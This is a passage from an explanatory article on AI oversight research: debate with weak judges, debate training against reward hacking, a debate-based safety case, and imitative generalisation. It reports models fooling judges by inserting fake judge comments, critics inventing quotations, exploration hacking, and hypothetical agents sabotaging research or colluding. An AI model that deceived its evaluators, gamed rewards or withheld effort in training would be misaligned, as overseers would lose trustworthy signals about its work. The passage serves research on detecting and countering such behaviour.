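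In another experiment, the adviser chose which answer to defend, as a deployed model would. It picked the right answer on 84% of the questions where nothing was hidden, but judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because a judge who always agrees with the adviser will also score 84% while rewarding every mistake. With an opponent present, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

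Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 study around such mistakes. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge then labels the solution right or wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems, 120 grid-pattern puzzles and about 740 competition mathematics problems.

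The scores in the table below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If a proposer were right 61% of the time, a judge who approved every solution would have an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Solution alone | With the proposer's defence | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
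| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

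Elasky and colleagues compare debate with the proposer's one-sided defence, and find that debate helped in five of the eight rows. If debate is compared with the solution alone, the gain for gpt-oss in mathematics disappears, because the defence had made the judge worse and debate only reversed that. The other four gains remain, although the other mathematics gain shrinks to five points.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that judges benefited from debate when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Being able to solve the problems was neither necessary nor enough. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and benefited greatly, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. Transcripts from the code and logic tasks showed that when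 gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, and it mostly summarised what each side had said. The judges that benefited nearly always checked. With so few pairs of models, though, it is hard to separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from those of general ability.

Even the successful judges may have been deferring to the critic more than learning from it. On code and logic, their scores were within three points of the critic's own. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that they often accepted its answers without checking them. Rebuttals made almost no difference to the stronger pairs. A developer could get similar labels by trusting the critic directly, but debate is meant for cases where people can't trust the stronger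 model.

A researcher who had worked on adversarial debate made a related objection. He thought the set-up was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to debate, because nobody has to argue for a falsehood. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate by rewarding judges who approve and reject in more balanced proportions. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the five rows where they had found a benefit. That answers the worry about macro-F1, but the experiment still doesn't show how a judge would respond to a critic that tried to mislead it.

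### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Real overseers usually have opinions before they hear any argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and several AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research. Someone who thinks these airliners never existed will probably believe the false statement. About half the participants began with a false general belief of this kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

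People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. When people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, they scored 58.4%. That was not significantly better than chance, so it is only weak evidence that the correction carried over.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the judges may still have been no better than chance at the end. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers from 92 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. Some of the improvement may also not be due to the debate, because the judges started well below 50%, and people who are partly guessing tend to drift back towards 50% when they answer again.

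AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But the larger models probably knew many of these facts already, so debate gave them little new information, and even Claude Sonnet 4 scored far higher than the human judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the hidden-text results.

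They also instructed AI judges to hold a false general belief. Under this instruction, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, although it helped some other models. The test may have measured obedience more than belief, because the prompt told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough.

### Predictable mistakes and juries

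A judge can be right nearly all the time and still be easy to exploit. Suppose the judge is a lawyer who misreads only clauses with a double negative, and 2% of a contract's clauses have one. She would read about 98% of a random sample of clauses correctly, but a dishonest debater who knows her weakness could steer every dispute towards a clause she misreads.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris et al. argue that systematic errors like this could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk if its members don't share the same bias.

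Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and juries of AI models. When they combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, their best result for people. Discussion among the human judges after the debate added nothing. With AI juries, the effect of discussion depended on which models were on the panel. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so minority judges there were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one.

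The mixed panels also had different personas, so their advantage may not have come from using different models. The debaters had to defend fixed statements, so they couldn't look for claims that a particular jury would reliably get wrong. The results therefore measure how juries do on ordinary questions, not on the worst-case questions where judge hacking is a problem.

### Letting the advisers reach agreement

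If weak judges struggle to decide between two clever arguments, the advisers could instead try to settle the matter themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions on which two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In each turn, the models identified the crux of their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer. After at most five turns, a weaker judge read the discussion and gave its own answer. The advisers were GPT-4o paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 paired with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

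Across 620 graduate-level and other expert questions, the judges averaged

- 19.6% without help,
- 49.2% after a debate,
- 57.0% after reading the two advisers' separate arguments, and
- 62.1% after a collaborative discussion.

One of the two proposed answers was always right, so guessing at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better. Collaboration helped the weakest judges most, who scored 6.3 points higher with it than with debate in a comparison using GPT-4o and Claude. Stronger judges scored about three points lower with collaboration than with debate.

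But the judge's own judgement rarely affected the result, so a weak judge loses little under this arrangement. The advisers reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The better adviser in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so a judge who knew which one to trust could have done slightly better by copying that adviser's initial answers.

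Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. They call it an *agreement trap* when both advisers settle on a wrong answer, and warn that people might rely too heavily on the false consensus. Their method is therefore a poor replacement for debate where dishonesty is the main concern, but it might be useful for combining the opinions of models that developers already have reason to trust.

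### A story can be quoted, but an intuition can't

These experiments give little evidence about the missing knowledge in Christiano's argument, because a debater in a hidden-text experiment can nearly always quote what the judge hasn't read. The story is short and fixed, and software can confirm that a quotation is real. Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so their judges often had to combine several passages, but each piece of evidence was still a line that someone could show them.

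Khan and colleagues say their results are limited to debates with verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. They add that stronger models may have knowledge in their parameters that they cannot easily cite and that no particular tool can verify. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study also had something like a quotation, such as an input on which a program fails or a square in a grid that breaks the proposed rule.

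The debater who says that a contract phrase tends to lead to litigation has no comparable evidence, because no single contract shows this. The judge can read a story in an hour and then answer the question, but if she were given the million contracts the debater learned from, she would have to learn from them much as it did.

Carro and colleagues' human judges faced a problem halfway between these cases, because the debaters argued from memory and nobody verified what they said. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' human judges reached with verified quotations, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to prove anything. The debaters could also state each fact in a sentence, which makes the facts easier to pass on than an intuition.

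A model can act on an intuition it can't explain by giving the judge only its verdict. If the critic correctly senses that a solution is wrong and the judge takes its word, she will label the solution correctly without hearing a reason. Two collaborating advisers could also agree because they share an intuition that neither can explain. But a judge who accepts verdicts without reasons will also accept one from a model that has only worked out what she finds believable.

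A direct test would use a model trained on a large set of recorded outcomes, such as which old contracts led to lawsuits. Two copies of the model would debate new contracts in front of a judge who could read each contract but had never seen the records. The experimenters would compare her accuracy after the debate with her accuracy before it and with the accuracy of the model's own predictions. She couldn't do well just by trusting the debater with the better track record, because both would be copies of the same model.

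## Training a model with debate as the reward

A judge who evaluates ordinary arguments well may do worse once training begins, because training selects for whatever wins her approval. Experiments that only count her correct verdicts can't detect this. They also can't show whether training a model with debate rewards improves its answers, which was the aim of the 2018 proposal.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first success at training debaters, after an attempt in 2023 brought no significant improvement. They trained a small Llama model to win debates against copies of itself about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. This made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, whereas training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. But the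 debaters had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, so the experiment could not show whether a model's own answers would improve.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the model's own answers to competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model scores the answers in place of a person. Kenton had also led the 2024 study of weak judges, but this time the team trained the debaters.

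A single model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training and solves about 66% of the problems alone. Alice's accuracy starts slightly below that and soon exceeds it. The setup simulates a developer using last year's model to supervise the next one.

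1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts accept her answer, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

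Bob loses some reward if he exceeds the word limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a companion post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that developers would deploy only Alice's first answer. Bob may therefore exaggerate or even lie, as long as her answers improve.

The team compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge scored her solution without hearing from Bob. In the other, a program compared her final answer with the true one, which gives a rough upper limit on performance. Otherwise, they used the true answers only to measure results.

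They needed them because Alice's reward rises both when she gets better at mathematics and when she gets better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, the team tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is correct and about 0 when the verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

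The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. The invented figures below describe a judge before and after Alice learns to fool it. She solves 75 of 100 problems correctly both times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 75 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 25 | 10 | 22 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 80% | 96% |
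| MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Alice's reward has gone up although her mathematics has not improved. The judge used to accept right answers 53 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference is now only 11 points, so training gives her much less incentive to answer correctly.

### Staying at the peak

When the judge worked alone, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. With debate, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level through many further steps of training. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. By the measure that Burns and colleagues used for students of weak supervisors, debate recovered

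(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. That percentage is imprecise, because the researchers trained on the true answers only once. If that run had ended a point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had ended a point lower, 57%.

What happened after the peaks matters more than the two-point difference between them. The researchers could find the baseline's peak because they had the answers. A developer working on a task without known answers would see only a rising reward, and would probably train well past the point where accuracy started to fall. Debate removes much of the need to stop at the right moment, but it takes longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trains Alice's solutions and partly because the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

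Kenton and colleagues also found that when Bob was absent, Alice fooled the judge by inserting comments into her solutions that posed as the judge's or Bob's. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial. When Bob was there to object, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

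Tricks like these also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, performance on new ones fell noticeably for the model that learned from true answers, but less for the model that learned to please the judge. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge is much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable tasks in a large training set could do disproportionate harm.

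### What the critic learned

In most runs, Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely later, because his reward fell when he persuaded the judge that Alice was right. He learned to point out steps she had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. The word limits prevented this, but they may also prevent useful criticism. A critic who finds that two annexes and a definition together ruin a contract may need more than 150 words to explain why.

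The team then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Debate still helped, and it helped more when Alice could answer Bob's critique. With that extra turn, her accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched her accuracy under the normal judge without it. Early tests had found no benefit from the extra turn under the normal judge. The transcripts were less encouraging than the scores, because Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and she replied with bold type, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did when Bob had the last word.

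It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on training the opponent. Critics that the team did not train did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse, so Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. But they also cite an experiment by Gould et al. (2026) that imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts. Critiques improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic as well added little.

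A concurrent experiment by Wells et al. (2026) resembled DeepMind's but had a more worrying result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with extra turns, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

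Accuracy can rise under such a bad judge because its two kinds of mistake have different effects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. If a judge rejects 90% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones, a right answer is still ten times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. In DeepMind's runs without a word limit, Bob may have won so consistently that even this difference disappeared.

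Several things could explain why DeepMind's judge held up better. Wells et al. used a model that had already mastered most of their problems, and they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think this limit was meant to leave the model room to improve. DeepMind had stronger models and harder problems, so both solving and criticising had to improve through training. DeepMind also kept critiques very short, and its failures without a length limit suggest that this mattered a great deal. Carro and colleagues discuss both experiments and consider preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

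### What a safety argument would need

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope that more accurate rewards will also make models safer. If training rewards a coding agent for tampering with its tests, the agent may learn a general habit of ignoring what its users want. The mathematics experiment didn't measure habits like that, but it came closest when the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's accuracy peaked about as high as usual. The team calls this a relatively mild test, since a model that has learned a bad aim may be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

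Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a developer would have to establish. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an imaginary AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The developers train the agent by debate before and during its use. The argument for safety has four claims.

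1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small during use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim requires the model to explore. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a model could protect a bad strategy by never trying the better alternative. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the debaters aren't doing it, but they say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively, and these models then resisted training meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research. When existing frontier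 models had enough information about their training, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about exploring less.

Training also has to converge on good play. DeepMind tested this by pitting Alice and Bob each against earlier and later versions of the other. After about 40% of training, neither was consistently improving, and there were no clear signs that they were cycling through the same strategies. This is some evidence of a stable outcome. But accuracy levelled off below what training on true answers achieved, so play can settle before the model has learned all it could. Guan and Hou's much smaller models hardly learned their game.

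Lechner and colleagues use a simple example to show how learning can get stuck. Alice answers a question that has two possible answers, using one of two arguments. The judge finds the truth if she uses the strong argument, whatever Bob says, but believes Bob if she uses the weak one. Alice doesn't know which argument is strong, so she keeps the same answer and argument until she loses, then tries another combination. If Bob always opposes her, she loses 1.5 times on average before she finds the right answer and the strong argument. If he always agrees with her, there is at least a one in four chance that she settles on the wrong answer with the weak argument and never finds out.

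Debate therefore needs a Bob who tries to win, and two models already disposed to deceive the judge could collude instead of competing. But competition can also hinder learning. Lechner and colleagues construct another case in which competing debaters may get half the questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake.

The second claim depends on the rules of the debate and on the judge. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to handle obfuscated arguments, so they need its stability assumption, that small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion. DeepMind's debates had no subclaims, so they didn't test this. The judge must also be free of serious systematic error. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many extra mistakes.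 In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees a label after each guess, *k* wrong labels cause roughly *k* extra mistakes. In their worst cases for debate, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* × *d*, where *d* is the number of mistakes the best learner might make with a perfect judge.

For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and an average of 1% of them, or ten, are bad. If sabotaging a paper requires 30 bad actions and the errors are independent, the chance of sabotage is less than one in a million. But an agent with the same average error rate could succeed by behaving perfectly in most runs and saving its bad actions for one of them. Buhl and colleagues rely on resetting the data centre to keep runs separate, and acknowledge that the argument fails if runs can coordinate. The argument also covers only settings where a few errors are tolerable,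 and they don't expect the most dangerous systems to meet that condition.

They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". DeepMind's later result supports one part of the argument by showing that debate can keep a weak judge's rewards informative while a stronger model trains against them. The result provides no evidence about deliberate underperformance, long arguments with untraceable errors, or human judges.

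### Correct answers and unspoken knowledge

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. An agent could meet that standard without telling anyone most of what it knows. It could also misbehave while giving correct answers, for example by passing on information it shouldn't, as Holland and colleagues showed.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge Christiano's problem in their safety case. They note that people or models may learn some truths only as rules of thumb, from many examples, and that nobody may be able to defend these rules step by step. They think this is especially plausible in AI research, where much depends on taste. They also warn that turning such knowledge into explicit arguments might require enormous trees of claims, in which case models might not learn to debate well in a realistic time.

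Debate training has one advantage over distillation here, because Alice writes her own answers and is rewarded if the judge accepts them, whereas a distilled agent learns to copy the overseer's answers. In mathematics, she can reach an answer through an intuition she can't explain and still get the reward if the judge can confirm the answer in some other way. A judge may have no other way to confirm a prediction about a contract. If Alice senses that the contract will lead to a lawsuit, but every reason she can state suggests it won't, she will usually get more reward by saying it won't. Training then teaches her to give the answer she can defend, even if her intuition is more reliable.

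DeepMind's main results measure how often Alice was right, not how much of the model's knowledge the debates revealed. A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring that. The researchers stopped training Alice and used the true answers to train Bob. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether her solutions were right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The two rewards are not directly comparable, and the researchers don't know whether the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. But even in mathematics, where Bob could often point to the line that was wrong, he found it harder to convince the judge than to recognise the error himself.

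## Imitative generalisation: putting what the data teach into a form people can use

If a debater has learned from a million contracts that a certain phrase leads to litigation, it has no short argument to give the judge. Christiano proposed a remedy about a month after he described the problem in 2020. Developers would search for a written explanation of the old contracts that let people who had read only the explanation predict the lawsuits. People could then apply the same explanation to questions whose answers are not in any archive.

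Christiano called this "learning the prior". He thought it might resolve the problem of inaccessible information, and he was pleased that it kept amplification and debate, because he had expected to have to rework both more heavily. Beth Barnes gave the method its more common name, *imitative generalisation*, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). She describes it as a research proposal rather than an algorithm, because it leaves several serious questions unanswered.

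### Scoring an explanation

Suppose a person has to forecast the outcomes of new cases from records of old ones. If there are only a few records, she can read them all and apply what she learns. If there are too many new cases for her to forecast, she can forecast a random sample, and developers can train a model to imitate her on the rest. The task becomes difficult when there are billions of records and she can read only a few pages. She then needs a set of notes, *z*, that contains the lessons of the records.

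A search program looks for the best notes by giving each candidate a score:

score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The first term is how plausible people find *z* before they see any records. The second adds up how well *z* accounts for the records. For each old case *x* with outcome *y*, P(y | x, z) is the probability people would give to *y* if they believed *z*. If the records are independent, it follows from Bayes's rule that the notes with the highest score are the ones people would consider most probable if they could study every record. The notes can express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for how fast a disease spreads.

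Training has four steps.

1. People judge the plausibility of some candidate notes, and judge some old outcomes in the light of them. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgement, because people can't score every candidate on every record.
2. The program searches for the notes with the highest score. As it moves on to new candidates, people supply fresh judgements and the developers retrain the models.
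3. People use the winning notes to answer a random sample of the new questions.
4. A final model learns to imitate those answers, and then answers the rest.

Nobody can put a sensible probability on several pages of text, so Barnes suggests asking people which of two candidates is more plausible and training on the comparisons.

In ordinary training, a network learns from old cases and applies what it has learned to new ones in a way that depends on its design. Under imitative generalisation, people apply what has been learned to the new cases. The models only have to predict human judgements on more cases of a kind they have already seen, and developers can check their predictions by asking people to judge a few more.

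This still guarantees good answers only on average. One reader imagined a final model that trains on *N* human answers, then answers 10*N* more questions from the same pool, with a 1/(10*N*) chance each time of giving a catastrophic answer. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that developers would need some other way to deal with such rare failures, but replied that without a method like this one, they would not even know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one.

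### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example is a set of photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebooks. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled ones are on grass.

A network trained in the usual way may learn that many white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky". That rule fits the labelled photographs as well as a rule about the dog does, but a network that learns it will misclassify huskies on grass.

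In imitative generalisation, *z* is a set of instructions for labelling the pictures. The scores below, which are invented, are natural logarithms for two sets of instructions that people have tried on 1,000 labelled photographs.

| | "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | "A dog standing on snow is a husky" |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −5 | −12 |
| Sum of the log likelihoods | −40 | −40 |
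| Score | −45 | −52 |

The two sets fit equally well. A sum of −40 means that, with either set, people typically gave the correct label a probability of about 96%. But people know that the name of a breed normally refers to the dog, not the ground under it, so they find the first set far more plausible. Its lead of 7 makes it about e⁷, or 1,100, times as probable as the second. People then use the first set to label the new photographs, including those of huskies on grass, and the final model learns from their labels.

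The human prior can decide between explanations only when they fit the data about equally well. Suppose that snow is easier to recognise than a wolf-like build. For each husky, people following the snow rule give the right label a probability of 99%, while people following the build rule give it only 90%. Each photograph of a husky then adds ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095, to the snow rule's score, so 74 of them cancel the build rule's lead of 7. More photographs like these would make things worse. Photographs of other breeds on snow would help, because the snow rule would mislabel them. The search might also find better instructions, such as ones that describe the dog more precisely and add that somebody happened to photograph these huskies in winter.

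### The explanation has to make the predictions

Developers could instead train a model to make the predictions and then ask it to justify them. But the justification can be false without affecting any prediction. In the earlier ice cream example, the model bases its predictions on Bob's habit of refusing ice cream every third day but learns to give cold weather as the reason.

With imitative generalisation, a person receives only the explanation and has to predict Bob's behaviour from it. Suppose there are records for 300 days and the weather has nothing to do with his refusals. If she uses the three-day rule with 99% confidence, her log likelihoods add up to about −3. With the cold-weather rule, the best she can do is ignore the temperature and assign a one-in-three probability to refusal every day, which gives a total of about −191. She may find the cold-weather rule much more sensible,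 but not by the factor of e¹⁸⁸ needed to make up the difference.

Debate lacked this test. Barnes explained to Filan that the search goes through the data once, in advance, and produces an explanation that contains the lessons. If two debaters then disagree about whether to use an argument from energy or from forces to solve a physics problem, they can look up what the explanation implies instead of going back over every example.

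For the contract lawyer, *z* might be a handbook on what leads to lawsuits. Suppose the best handbook attributes many of the weak cues, such as oddly spaced deadlines, to one party having bullied the other in negotiation. The lawyer can then look for signs of bullying in a new contract and consider them when judging whether the contract serves her client, something no archive records.

### When the explanation is a library

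With only a few pages of notes, the lawyer would forecast about as well as someone with a good briefing, and worse than someone who had spent years practising on the records. For her to match a network trained on a million contracts, *z* would probably have to be far longer than anyone could read.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* imagines a person who can spend a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. She reads only the articles she needs, and a model that could imitate her answers would know much more than she does unaided. Christiano's version uses amplification or debate to find the relevant passages. In debate, two models argue over what to predict about a case, assuming that everything in *z* is true, and each cites the few passages that support its side. Imitative generalisation therefore depends on one of the methods it is supposed to repair. Christiano acknowledged that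 amplification and debate would have to meet a slightly higher standard than before, and might not meet even the old one.

Using a library to make one prediction is relatively easy, because most of its contents are irrelevant to any particular case. The prior is harder to judge because it depends on all the statements in the library together, and a person can think about only a few of them at a time. For 1,000 statements that are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000 if they are independent, but 99% if they must be either all true or all false.

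Geoffrey Irving hoped that people could judge small groups of statements and that developers could combine their judgments into a figure for the whole. A variation on an example from *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows why this can fail. Someone rolls a four-sided die, and *z* contains three claims about the result.

- In one version, the claims are "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3".
- In the other, they are "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4".

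In both versions, each claim has a probability of one half and each pair of claims has a probability of one quarter. But the three claims in the first version can never all be true, whereas in the second they are all true whenever the die shows a 1. A judge who checks the claims only singly and in pairs can't tell the impossible version from the possible one. With thousands of claims, a dishonest debater could defend an incoherent *z* by pointing out that every small part of it is reasonable. Irving and Rohin Shah thought progress would require either ruling out arguments that exploit such structures or showing that these arguments always have a simple rebuttal.

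### Searching for something words may not hold

Gradient descent can't search over texts, because there is no small step from one word to the next, so a program has to propose whole changes and try them. If this takes much more compute than training a network directly, the method won't be competitive. Christiano and Barnes suggest having people write or revise explanations and training a model to imitate how they do it, so that the search tries changes a person might think of. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that nothing they had in mind seemed likely to work in its current form, though some completely impractical versions would do roughly the right thing.

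Barnes thinks a more serious difficulty is that text may be a poor way to convey some knowledge. Describing a breed of dog in words is probably much harder than teaching someone to recognise it from examples. Diagrams might help with dogs, because human eyesight is so good. It is much less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold, and Barnes thinks that writing out everything AlphaFold has learned would be horribly inefficient and would leave the reader with no idea what was going on.

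"Copy the output of this large neural network" is also a very short explanation that fits almost any set of records. People who follow it predict as well as the network does but understand nothing, so they still don't know whether the network will be right about huskies on grass. Barnes wanted people's prior to count heavily against such a black box, so that an explanation that revealed any of the network's structure would beat it. She thought this was probably doable, but very confusing.

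The contract example suggests that a prior alone could not make people favour the handbook over the outcome-trained model. If people give the model's predictions a probability of 92% and the handbook's 80%, in line with their accuracy, the model gains about 0.22 in log-likelihood per contract. Its lead is about 220 on 1,000 contracts and about 220,000 on a million. No reasonable person finds "trust the model" e^220,000 times less plausible than a handbook, especially as the model is the better forecaster. Developers could forbid black-box models, but the lawyer would then be left with the handbook's 80% unless they could work out what the model had learned.

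### Networks with labels on their parts

Barnes's alternative to a long text is a neural network with written annotations. For example, neuron 327 might be annotated as responding to dogs' ears, and the last neuron as indicating a husky. The program adjusts the network and the annotations together, searching for a combination that people find plausible and that leads them to the right labels. It can start from a network already trained on the labelled photographs.

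The advantage is that people don't have to understand every part. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. To follow written instructions, he would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel, working out where the edges are. If he had circuits marked "floppy ears", "tail" and "fluffy coat", he could run them and reason from the results.

But the notes must be true. Some false notes would lead people to wrong answers. If the notes described a boat detector as a detector of pointy ears, someone relying on them would mislabel dogs. A snow detector marked "husky" would not cause such errors on the labelled photographs, since every husky in them is on snow. Barnes relies on the prior to catch this mistake. A person who saw the husky neuron respond to snow, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, would reject the design as implausible.

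That safeguard has a gap. If people can simply run the network and read its last neuron, their predictions depend only on the note attached to that neuron. The notes on all the other neurons could be made up without making the predictions less accurate. Only the plausibility score would then constrain those notes, and appealing but false notes score well. To close the gap, developers would need to ask people questions that they can answer only by using the network's inner parts, such as whether the dog in the picture has a tail.

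The proposal is close to *microscope AI*, an idea of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers train a network, examine what it has learned, and use those insights themselves without deploying the network. Imitative generalisation would search directly for something people can understand, instead of training a network first and interpreting it afterwards. Both depend on being able to put most of what the network knows into a form people can understand. The OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the neurons in several image networks, is a modest precedent. Barnes reports that its team learned a lot from playing with it about how to tell dog breeds apart. Irving later wrote that he expected *z* to end up as a network's weights or something like them, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation might then collapse into a version of microscope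 AI.

### An explanation with no diamond in it

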